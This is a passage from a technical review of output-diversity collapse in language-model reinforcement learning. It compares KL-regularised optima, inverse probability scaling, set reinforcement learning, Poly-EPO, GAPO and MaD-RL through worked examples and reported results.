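In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio formula to argue that training often loses diversity because the optimum of its objective has little diversity. They identify two causes. First, a weak penalty turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. Second, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, however weak the penalty.

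*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same optimum that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives every output some probability if the reference model does. That is true only in the sense that no output becomes impossible, since nobody will ever see an output with odds of 10⁴³ to one against it.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good outputs, picks the good output z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good output y the reward

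r(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

In the clinic example, if names A and B both originally earn a reward of 1, MARA leaves A's reward at 1 and raises B's to 1.11. MARA therefore adjusts the rewards so that the target is an even spread over all good outputs, while bad outputs keep their original scores.

MARA was tested on three kinds of task, including conversation and drug design. In the conversational task, adding MARA to the training algorithm raised a small language model's score on a separate reward model from 1.28 to between 1.45 and 1.60. It also raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.9 to between 4.1 and 4.6. But a measure of differences in meaning hardly changed, and stayed below its value before training. In drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring candidate molecules (in one comparison, 6,834 rather than 6,569).

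In the remaining test, a model earned 1 for printing either "1" or "2" and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs came to print a single number, usually "1", which the starting model favoured. Many of the MARA runs printed the two numbers about equally often. Because the two numbers earn equal rewards, the optimum of the ordinary objective keeps them in the same proportions as the starting model. Unless that model already printed "1" nearly every time, the ordinary runs collapsed further than their objective required, so the objective alone can't explain the collapse.

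### Collapse among equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at how training moves. They study a simple model that has one adjustable number for each outcome and follows the exact direction in which expected reward rises fastest. For outcomes i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

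pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains faster.

Suppose an assistant names A in 60% of replies and B in 20%, and gives unusable replies the rest of the time. Names earn 1 and unusable replies earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both names are 0.2 above average, and the ratio shifts towards A at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. Following the equation as training removes the unusable replies gives:

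| Unusable replies | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| 1% | 90.3% | 8.7% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 3.1% | 31 to 1 |

Discarding the unusable replies and changing nothing else would have left A with 75% and B with 25%.

Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal is stronger than their equation supports. If A and B are the only possible outputs and earn the same reward, neither ever scores above average, so their probabilities don't change. They drift only when a worse output is also possible, and the drift slows as that output becomes rare.

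Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an outcome by how often it appears among the sampled replies. If 12 of 16 replies give A and 4 give B, each A gets 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, so outcomes with equal rewards become equally likely. The scaled reward depends on the policy, so it is no longer an output-level reward.

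Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the evidence and the full list of valid ones is known. They compared it with GRPO, a common algorithm that judges each reply against others to the same prompt, and used a KL penalty in both versions. Scaling raised the share of valid hypotheses the model found from 16% to 44% in causal puzzles, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% in logical puzzles about genes. Scaling depends on having enough samples to estimate frequencies. With four replies per group, the model found only 18% of the valid causal hypotheses.

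In another experiment, a grid had two equally rewarded goals, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. Ordinary GRPO reached the first goal almost every time, while the scaled version reached both about equally often. The starting imbalance comes partly from the grid, since choosing evenly among the 42 paths would lead to the first goal 83% of the time. Even the scaled version used only a few of the paths to each goal.

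### A model that cannot represent the target

Dymetman considers a reward of 1 for any valid output and 0 for any invalid one. Expected reward is the same for every policy that always gives valid outputs. As the weight β of a KL penalty shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its invalid outputs removed and the proportions of the others unchanged. In theory, weakening the penalty therefore brings the policy closer to perfect validity without losing variety among valid outputs.

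Dymetman argues that real models can miss this target because they may be unable to represent it or because training may fail to find it. In his example, a model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the result is valid if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid, as are 35% of the starting model's outputs. But the policy has to choose the third symbol based only on the second, without access to the first.

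Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 with β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone with β = 0.1. The policy could not have covered all nine valid sequences without also producing invalid ones, which explains why it lost most of them. But it could have kept 111 and 222 by choosing its first symbol at random and copying it twice. This always produces a valid sequence and stays closer to the starting model than writing 000 every time, so it scores higher under the objective for every β above zero. The collapse from three sequences to one was therefore a failure of optimisation.

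Dymetman found such a failure directly. A model that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed when training began with a very weak penalty. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

As a remedy, he suggests training on a different measure of distance from the filtered model, one that heavily penalises a policy for missing valid outputs. In the three-symbol example, the best policy by that measure kept more variety but produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, barely better than the starting model. A model that cannot represent the target has to give up some validity or some variety, and for a medical or mathematical question, most people would rather give up variety.

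The three papers disagree about what causes collapse and about the right proportions of outputs. Suppose outputs A and B earn equal rewards and the reference model favours A by 9 to 1.

| Paper | Main cause of collapse | Where the remedy aims |
|---|---|---|
| GX-Chen and colleagues | The objective's optimum | 50/50 |
| Sinha and colleagues | Common outcomes gaining faster during training | 50/50 |
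| Dymetman | A weak penalty on a limited model | 90/10 |

Dymetman's remedy preserves what the reference model already does, so it would not give patient B an equal chance. The other two remedies would also give different results from each other if "A" received a reward of 1, "B" received 0.5, and both counted as good. MARA would still target a 50/50 split, while inverse probability scaling would target two-thirds "A".

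### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The reverse divergence, which standard RLHF uses, averages ln(π/p*) over outputs from the policy π. The forward divergence averages ln(p*/π) over outputs from the target p*. If the target is an even split between A and B and the policy always answers A, the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, but the forward divergence is infinite because the policy never gives an answer that the target gives half the time.

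Several researchers blame reverse KL divergence for collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that collapse happens because training tends to reinforce the first good solution it finds, and proposes approximating the forward divergence instead. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the field's focus on reverse KL and note that training often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed within several.

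GX-Chen and colleagues reply that both divergences are zero only at the target, so a flexible enough model can reach it either way. They distinguish the distance to the target from the penalty for leaving the reference model. Changing that penalty to forward KL does move the target, but not by much in the 90/10 example. Equal rewards still leave 90/10, and with β = 0.05, a 0.1 reward advantage for A raises its share to 96.6%, compared with 98.5% under reverse KL. Their argument applies to models that can reach the target and Dymetman's to models that can't, so the two are compatible. Neither toy example shows how far large language models fall short of their targets, which has to be measured.

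Two further experiments suggest that collapse depends on the training method and the penalty used. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained a policy over 100 actions with two separate, equally rewarded regions. GRPO covered both regions whenever it had a KL penalty, which contradicts the claim that collapse is inevitable. They were criticising on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. That method always collapsed to the region that the starting policy slightly favoured. The copy prefers answers like the one it has seen, which is usually a common one. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several penalties in a setting where rewards and penalties were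 calculated exactly. Forward KL, reverse KL and entropy penalties all either lowered accuracy or moved further from the reference model's mix of correct answers than a new penalty, CoKL, did.

The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled replies, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that an estimate can be right on average while pushing the policy in the wrong direction. One common way of implementing the penalty has no effect on average. Another, popularised by GRPO, does not optimise the stated objective. In tests on mathematical problems, the only implementation with the correct average direction trained stably and produced better models. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not diversity, but their results mean researchers can't assume that training was moving a model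 towards π*.

### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

Concern about RLHF's effect on diversity predates these theories. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF made answers less varied, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Researchers have since studied which stage of training is responsible.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, on 15 tasks. It measures how much 16 sampled answers to each prompt differ in meaning. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data: supervised fine-tuning (imitating example responses), DPO, and reinforcement learning. A third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

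| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety happened before any reinforcement learning. Think's training examples came from only two other models, and imitating a narrow set of examples produces a narrow model even if the training objective is perfectly matched. Instruct was trained on examples from a wider range of sources. A KL penalty added after this imitation stage would have anchored the policy to a reference model that had already lost much of its variety.

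The comparison does not prove that the data caused the difference. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, and the two datasets differ in several ways, so Karouzos and colleagues call for experiments that change the data directly. Reinforcement learning had a small effect on average, but on a set of school mathematics problems it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. That stage used no KL penalty, so the 90/10 formula does not apply, but rewarding correct answers still allows the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe.

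The effect of raters is harder to assess because the Olmo comparison did not vary who made the judgements. In principle, raters affect outputs through the reward gap, so a perfectly balanced group would remove the gap but leave the reference model's 90% unchanged.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Some loss of diversity is welcome. If a base model gives nine different wrong answers to a sum and a trained model gives none, the trained model is less varied but better. To separate this kind of loss from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The figure was about 60% for mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another.

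The models that skipped the first two stages kept their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. For stories, judges preferred the fully trained models to the base model more than 97% of the time, although differences in meaning between stories had fallen by 63%. Full training therefore helps someone who wants one good story, but it may not help a teacher who asks for 30 different ones.

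Lost variety can also make repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on the mathematics problems by 24 percentage points but raised Think's by only 0.4. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, every model's most common answer was less accurate than a single answer.

How variety is measured affects these conclusions. In Think's stories, variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in models that generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The entropy of each step stayed constant during training because a preset schedule fixed the amount of noise, yet the finished pictures became increasingly alike.

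Even a good measure of spread does not show which answers the model favours. A policy that answers A 90% of the time has the same entropy as one that answers B 90% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot identify which perspectives a model has lost.

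## How can training reward groups of outputs or their proportions?

Training can score several outputs together instead of one at a time. In the simplest version for the clinic, the software samples two separate replies to the same prompt and gives the pair a score of 1 if they name different patients and 0 if they name the same one. If the policy names A with probability p, the average score is

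p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

When a policy chooses between A and B, the chance that two independent replies differ is 0 if it always names A, 0.42 if it names A 70% of the time, and 0.5, the maximum, if it names each half the time. No reward on single replies can make the even split score higher than every other policy.

The same method works for uneven splits. In the survey where 70% of people would say "yes", a designer could give a pair of simulated answers 0.4 if both are "yes", 0.7 if there is one of each and 0 if both are "no". If the policy says "yes" with probability p, the average score is 0.4p² + 0.7 × 2p(1 − p) = 1.4p − p², which is highest when p is 0.7. But the average changes little near that peak, from 0.49 for a policy at 70% to 0.48 for one at 60%. The scores of individual pairs typically differ from the average by about 0.2, so it takes thousands of pairs to tell the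 two policies apart.

The replies in a pair have to be separate samples. If one response could contain both names, a policy could write "A, B" every time and earn the full score without randomizing between them.

### What a group of a given size can express

Let f be any fixed reward for n separate outputs. Its average is

Σ π(y₁)π(y₂)…π(yₙ) f(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ),

where the sum runs over every possible group. Each term multiplies n probabilities by a fixed number, so the average is a polynomial of degree at most n in the policy's probabilities. With n = 1, this is the linear J. The reverse also holds, because some reward on n outputs produces any given polynomial of degree n or less. A term with fewer than n probabilities causes no trouble. The probabilities add up to 1, so we can multiply the term by their sum until it has n of them.

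Rewards for pairs of outputs can therefore express every quadratic goal. For variance, the reward is half the squared difference between the two payoffs. If the policy produces payoffs of 0 and 10 equally often, the two payoffs in a pair differ half the time, so the average reward is ½ × ½ × 100 = 25, as before.

Rewards for pairs of outputs can also represent every quadratic function of people's expected utilities, the form Epstein and Segal derived for a society that prefers fair tosses. The product of A's and B's expected utilities is the average of u_A(y₁)u_B(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the first and second outputs in a pair. At the clinic, their example W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂ gives a pair a reward of 1 if it names different patients and λ if it names the same one twice.

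With three patients, a pair reward can conflict with other ideas of fairness. A policy that splits its replies 50/50/0 among the patients produces different names in half of all pairs, while one that splits them 80/10/10 does so in 34%. The first policy earns a higher pair reward, but someone who cares most about the patient with the smallest chance would prefer the second, which gives that patient a 10% chance rather than zero.

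No fixed group size can express entropy exactly. The average score of a fixed-size group is a polynomial in the output probabilities, and a polynomial's slope stays finite as a probability p approaches 0, while the slope of −p ln p, that output's contribution to entropy, grows without limit. Larger groups get closer. Entropy is the sum of an endless series: the chance that a second output differs from the first, plus half the chance that two further outputs both differ from the first, plus a third of the chance that three do, and so on. With four outputs we can score the first three terms. For an even split between A and B, they add up to 0.667, close to the true entropy of 0.693. For a 99/1 split, they add up to 0.028, half the true value of 0.056, because a group of four seldom contains the rare output.

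Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) call this limit the "polynomial trap" in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, which studies rewards that depend on how often an answer appears among K samples. For polynomial rewards of low enough degree, they give estimates that are correct on average. For a logarithmic reward, they prove that the worst-case error in the training signal cannot shrink faster than 1/K², so doubling K cuts the error to about a quarter at best.

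Training can avoid the limit by using the policy's probability for each output, as the entropy bonus of Xiao and colleagues does. This doesn't help with final answers, because a language model can reach "12" through too many chains of reasoning to add up all their probabilities. Developers instead have to count how often "12" comes up in sampled outputs.

### Set reinforcement learning

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) named this kind of training "set reinforcement learning" in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term only when no fixed reward on single outputs can reproduce the average of the group score. A group score that simply averages each output's own reward does not qualify, because maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

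A group score can be nonlinear in the policy's output probabilities without favouring variety. Suppose a group of four answers earns 1 if at least one is correct, and each is independently correct with probability p. The average score is then 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is highest when p = 1, so a deterministic policy that always gives the same correct answer is optimal. A deterministic policy is also optimal for any other fixed reward on the best of several outputs.

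In set reinforcement learning, every output in a group gets the same credit, which is the group's score minus the average score. Suppose the clinic's policy names A 75% of the time, so that pairs average 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. A pair with two different names scores 1, which pushes up the probabilities of both names with a strength of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. A pair with two "A" replies scores 0, which pushes A down with a strength of 0.375 for each reply. An "A" reply is paired with "B" a quarter of the time, so its average credit is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. The average credit for "B" is 0.75 − 0.375 = +0.375, so the rarer name gains even though both replies in a pair always get equal credit.

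Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to language models in *Poly-EPO*. Sampling many separate groups for each prompt would take a lot of compute, so they sample one batch of responses and form overlapping groups from it. A batch of eight contains 70 different groups of four. Each response's credit is the average credit of the groups that contain it, and an ordinary learning algorithm can use this average in place of its usual credit. They prove that the update is correct on average, up to a constant factor.

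Orney and colleagues' method has the same goal as leave-one-out credit, although they distinguish the two. Leave-one-out credit compares a group's score with the score it would have had without a given output. The score of the other outputs doesn't depend on the one left out, so subtracting it changes the noise in the update but not its average direction. Other ways of dividing credit can change the goal. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from leave-one-out contributions, but uses them to split a group's diversity score unevenly among its members. The split preserves the group's average reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the update follows the average group score.

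### Rewarding variety and correctness together

Poly-EPO scores a group of responses by multiplying their average reward by the group's diversity. A second language model sorts the responses by reasoning strategy, and diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of responses. Multiplying reward by diversity is meant to prevent a model from scoring high through variety alone or correctness alone.

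It can also favour wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a problem use algebra and are correct, and the eighth uses geometry and is wrong. A group of four algebraic attempts scores 1 × ¼ = 0.25, while a group of three algebraic attempts and the geometric one scores ¾ × ½ = 0.375. The wrong attempt therefore gets a credit of +0.06, and each correct one gets slightly negative credit. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a strategy that fails at first may succeed with practice.

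If geometry never succeeds on this problem, the incentive to give some wrong answers remains. When a share s of attempts is correct and the rest are wrong in the same way, the average score for groups of four is s/2 − s⁴/4. This is highest when s is about 0.79, so the highest-scoring policy is wrong about a fifth of the time. Counting only the strategies that reach a correct answer would remove this incentive, but it would also stop rewarding promising failures.

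Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 53,000 mathematical problems. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO and with GRPO plus a bonus for responses whose strategy is rare in the batch. Their main measure was how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. Poly-EPO improved this by up to 20% on held-out tests, and its advantage grew with k. At 32 attempts, the model before this training began to outperform both versions of GRPO.

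During training, the number of distinct strategies among correct responses rose steadily with Poly-EPO, stayed about the same when the bonus was used, and fell with plain GRPO after roughly 200 steps. This is weaker evidence, because the same model sorted strategies for both this measurement and Poly-EPO's reward. The results for repeated attempts and majority voting do not have that problem. In majority voting, Poly-EPO was at least as accurate as the alternatives, although its votes were more spread out.

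None of this shows that set reinforcement learning can produce a chosen mix of outputs. Poly-EPO's score increases with the number of strategies in a group but doesn't specify how often the model should use each one.

### Counting shares

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) let designers specify such proportions directly. Their example is a model that should always write about sports and mention a female character in half of its texts. They call the first requirement pointwise, because each text either meets it or doesn't, and the second distributional. Many distributions satisfy both, so they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

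When the only requirement concerns female characters, the solution multiplies the probability of every text that mentions one by the same number, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the original model mentions a female character in 20% of its texts and the target is half, that number is 4, because 0.2 × 4 equals the 0.8 probability of the other texts. Texts that mention a female character keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do texts that don't. Khalifa and colleagues then trained GPT-2 towards this target by weighting each sampled text by its target probability divided by the probability of sampling it. A text gets a large weight if the sampling model produces it too rarely, and the weight shrinks as the model produces it more often.

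Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, replaced this calculation with counting. They had found that GPT-4o, asked to select one country from a list, chose Japan 75% of the time. Their method, Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO), samples a group of replies to the same prompt and works out what share of the valid ones each item has. With L valid items, a valid reply earns

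1 − (share − 1/L),

and an invalid one earns −1. Common items therefore earn less than rare ones.

After training on random lists, Qwen2.5 models chose almost evenly from lists on new subjects. Their answers also became more varied when the prompt contained no list. When Anschel and colleagues asked for one item from a category 500 times, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict marking of the answer's format and rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under lenient marking, although Anschel and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on standard tests.

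Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, extended the method from even splits to any stated proportions. In this work from Meta, published in September, training repeats four steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a group of outputs.
2. Assign each output to a category, such as the language it is written in.
3. Count each category's share of the group.
4. Reward each output by its category's target share minus its observed share.

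Suppose the clinic wants a 50/50 split and a group of eight replies contains six "A"s and two "B"s. Each "A" gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and each "B" gets 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, −0.125, which leaves −0.125 for "A" and +0.375 for "B". These match the pair reward's averages at 75% A, because the two methods have the same objective when the target is an even split.

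Designers choose the categories, and these solve a problem that affected preference matching. If "coffee" and "a cup of coffee" belong to the same category, adding the second wording no longer increases coffee's share. The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* lacks this protection. It also compares a group of responses with a target, but it builds the target from the responses' rewards, giving equally good responses equal probability. An answer with three wordings would then get three times the probability of an equally good answer with one.

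Matching category proportions doesn't ensure variety within each category. A model could meet a target of 20% Hindi by repeating a single stock response. Khalifa and colleagues' target distribution rules this out by keeping the original model's variety within each category, whereas MaD-RL uses a KL penalty to discourage it.

### Why the counting rule pursues the target

Write q(z) for the policy's probability of category z and t(z) for its target. A natural distribution-level objective is

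F(π) = −½ Σ (q(z) − t(z))²,

which is 0 when every share is on target and negative otherwise. If q(z) rises slightly, F changes at the rate t(z) − q(z), which is the reward in MaD-RL.

At the clinic, F simplifies to −(p − ½)². Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B, starting at 75% A, raises F from −0.0625 to −0.0576, a gain of 0.0049. Calculating the gain from the rewards gives almost the same result. A's reward is −0.25 and B's is +0.25, so moving 0.01 of probability from A to B adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

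The general argument uses a standard identity from reinforcement learning. Let ∇ stand for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as training adjusts the model's parameters. Then

∇q(z) = the average, over outputs y from π, of [1 if y is in category z, otherwise 0] × ∇ ln π(y).

Multiplying by t(z) − q(z) and adding up the categories gives

∇F = the average of (t(z) − q(z)) × ∇ ln π(y),

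where z is now the category of y. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the same formula with the reward r(y) in place of t(z) − q(z). An algorithm built for rewards on single outputs can therefore climb a distribution-level objective, provided that each output's reward is the current slope of that objective. Nothing here depends on the squared error, so the method works for any F with a well-defined slope.

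Kulkarni and colleagues point out that this argument uses the policy's true shares, while training uses counts from a small group. One source of error is that each output counts towards its own category's share. With a 70/30 target and groups of eight, this makes the average rewards balance at about 73% instead of 70%. Counting only the other seven outputs would correct this error. An even target is unaffected.

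### Rewards that must keep changing

The rewards of −0.25 for "A" and +0.25 for "B" are correct only when the policy names A 75% of the time. If the clinic kept them fixed and trained to the end, the policy would always name B, and F would fall from −0.0625 to −0.25. At the target, an even split, both rewards are 0, and keeping them fixed at 0 would not favor the even split over any other policy.

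So scoring each output can train a model towards a distribution-level goal if the scores change with the policy, but no fixed score for each output expresses that goal. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, which covers only fixed rewards.

Set reinforcement learning gives a fixed score only to a whole group of outputs. We can define a single output's reward as the average score of the groups that contain it, but Orney and colleagues note that this reward depends on the policy. For the clinic's pairs, "A" gets a reward of 1 − p and "B" gets a reward of p, so both rewards change with p.

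This difference affects how designers can measure progress. With a fixed reward on pairs, a higher average score means a better policy, because the average is itself the goal. With MaD-RL's changing rewards, a policy that misses the target can have a higher average than one that meets it. If the target is 70% A, a policy exactly on target has an average reward of 0. A policy at 60% earns 0.1 for each "A" and −0.1 for each "B", which averages 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Training still moves this policy towards 70%, because each step raises the probability of the output that currently earns more, but the designers have to track the distance from the target separately.

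### A game against a changing target

Changing rewards can also be thought of as an opponent's choices. "Twice the smaller chance" is the lower of two ordinary expected rewards: 2p, from a reward of 2 for "A" and 0 for "B", and 2(1 − p), from the reverse. Maximising it means maximising expected reward against an opponent who always picks the reward that gives the lower score. If the policy favours "A", the opponent rewards only "B". When the policy produces "A" and "B" equally often and the opponent picks each reward equally often, neither can gain by changing.

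Every concave objective can be described similarly, using a larger collection of fixed rewards with a constant added to each. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) uses this fact to handle goals about final answers. In its game, the second player chooses a target distribution, and the policy's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's probability under that target. Mohri, Schneider and Wu prove that the game has the same solution as the original problem, which includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

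When the goal is an ordinary expected reward, the second player has only one option and the target never moves. Other goals produce rewards that depend on how often an answer occurs:

| Goal | Reward for an answer |
|---|---|
| Highest entropy | −ln(share) |
| Lowest chance that two answers match | 1 − share |
| Match a stated distribution | ln(target share) − ln(share) |

The first of these rewards was already in use as a rule of thumb for encouraging variety, and the game shows what that reward optimises. The second is the pair reward again, which is the same as GAPO's reward apart from a constant. Mohri, Schneider and Wu prefer it to the logarithm for small groups because it cannot become very large.

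Their language-model experiments instead rewarded answers for agreeing with the most common answer to a question and its paraphrase. This improved accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3 to 9 percentage points. The experiments are useful evidence that the algorithm works, but because this goal narrows the distribution, they provide little evidence about how well the method would reproduce a chosen mix.

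### Four ways to measure distance from the target

Designers can measure a policy's distance from the target in several ways. The reward depends on the measure's slope, so each measure gives different rewards. Kulkarni and colleagues compared squared error (L2), the two directions of KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. In the table, t is a category's target share and q is its actual share. The last three columns show the rewards when the target is 50%.

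| Measure | Reward | Share of 75% | Share of 25% | Share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | t − q | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| Forward KL | t/q − 1 | −0.33 | +1.00 | +49 |
| Reverse KL | ln(t/q) | −0.41 | +0.69 | +3.91 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ ln((t + q)/2q) | −0.09 | +0.20 | +1.62 |

Squared error and forward KL differ mainly in how they reward rare categories. Squared error gives an output from a category at 1% about twice the reward of one from a category at 25%, while forward KL gives it 49 times as much. The larger reward helps restore a category that has almost disappeared, but it can also destabilise training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* sets out to approximate forward KL but trains with squared error for this reason.

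Small groups limit these differences. A category that appears in a group of 16 has an observed share of at least 1/16. With a target of 20%, its forward KL reward is therefore at most 0.2 × 16 − 1 = 2.2, even if its true share is 1%, which would give a reward of 19.

GRPO removes some of the remaining differences because it divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In the group with six "A"s and two "B"s, every measure in the table then gives each "A" about −0.58 and each "B" about +1.73. With only two categories and no other reward, all four versions therefore make the same update. The division also removes information about how far the group is from its target, so a small gap can cause as large an update as a big one. The choice of measure matters when there are more categories or when the reward also includes correctness.

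### Results on mathematics and code

Kulkarni and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, for all their experiments. In the first, the model had to pick one of five correct answers, such as one of the five oceans. In the others, it had to solve mathematical problems in any of five human languages, or programming problems in any of five programming languages. The uniform target assigned 20% to each category, while the peaked target assigned a third to each of three categories and nothing to the other two. The peaked target excluded English and Chinese on the mathematical problems, and Python and C++ on the programming problems.

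By default, the model wrote nearly all its mathematics in English and its programs in Python. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages, so that later training could sample each of them. The test prompts did not specify a language.

Training for correctness alone upset the balance that this fine-tuning had created. The model moved towards Chinese on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), towards Spanish on MATH (harder mathematics problems), and back to Python on CodeContests (programming problems). With the uniform target, every MaD-RL configuration stayed closer to an even split than the best run trained only for correctness.

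The peaked target was harder. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from it for squared error and reverse KL. The accuracy figures for MaD-RL cover all four measures and both targets.

| Problems | Distance, squared error | Distance, reverse KL | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 0.006 | 80–84% | 87% |
| MATH | 0.029 | 0.007 | 38–45% | 47% |
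| CodeContests | 0.095 | 0.006 | 32–35% | 38% |

A model that still wrote a quarter of its programs in the two excluded languages and divided the rest evenly would have a distance of about 0.095. At a distance of 0.006, it would write fewer than 2% of its programs in those languages.

Reverse KL fitted the target best in five of the six combinations of problem set and target, but forward KL was consistently best in the simpler task of picking one of five answers. The experiments do not show why the results differed. Squared error usually fitted worst in both settings, which suggests that the simplest counting rule is not the best one for uneven targets.

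Accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with correctness-only training. Some loss is unsurprising when the target excludes the languages in which the model programs best. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from using weaker languages and how much from solving problems less well within each language, because each trained model chose the language for each problem. Compared with the fine-tuned model that training started from, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher.

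That freedom to choose also limits what we can learn from the distances. They describe 800 answers pooled across 200 problems, so a model that always used Hindi for one fifth of the problems and never for the others would fit the uniform target as well as a model that mixed languages on every problem. This may be acceptable for a company that wants a multilingual dataset, but it would be unfair at the clinic. A policy that always names A for half of the prompts and always names B for the other half has perfect overall proportions, but its choice on any particular prompt is never random.

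Kulkarni and colleagues describe a way of counting outputs for each of these aims. Counting within the group for one prompt pushes the policy towards the target mix on each prompt, while counting across a whole batch of prompts pushes it only towards the right overall total.

### When a category disappears

In some runs, a category that should have had a fifth or a third of the outputs fell below 2%. This is hard to reverse, because training can only reward outputs it samples. If a category's share is 2%, about 72% of groups of 16 outputs contain no example of it, since 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72. If its share is 0.1%, about 98% of groups contain none.

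In the extreme case, every output in a group belongs to the same category. All the outputs then get the same distributional reward, so subtracting the group's average leaves each with zero. A clinic policy that has collapsed to "A" gets no push towards B from any of the four measures, although it scores badly on all of them. The even split would still score better under the objective, but the samples provide no signal for learning it.

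The initial fine-tuning made such losses less likely but did not prevent them. Larger groups would take more compute but would also help, since a category with a 2% share is missing from only about 27% of groups of 64.

When designers know which outputs are missing, they can train the model to produce them directly. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) does this for patients with several correct diagnoses. Its group reward divides the credit for each correct diagnosis by how often it appears in the group, much as Sinha and colleagues' method does, so the total equals the number of distinct correct diagnoses. A separate training term raises the probability of correct diagnoses even if the group contains none of them. The clinic could use the same approach, because it knows both patients' names. The approach is less useful for poems or proof strategies,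 because nobody has a complete list of what the model might have produced.

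## When should each output be judged on its own?

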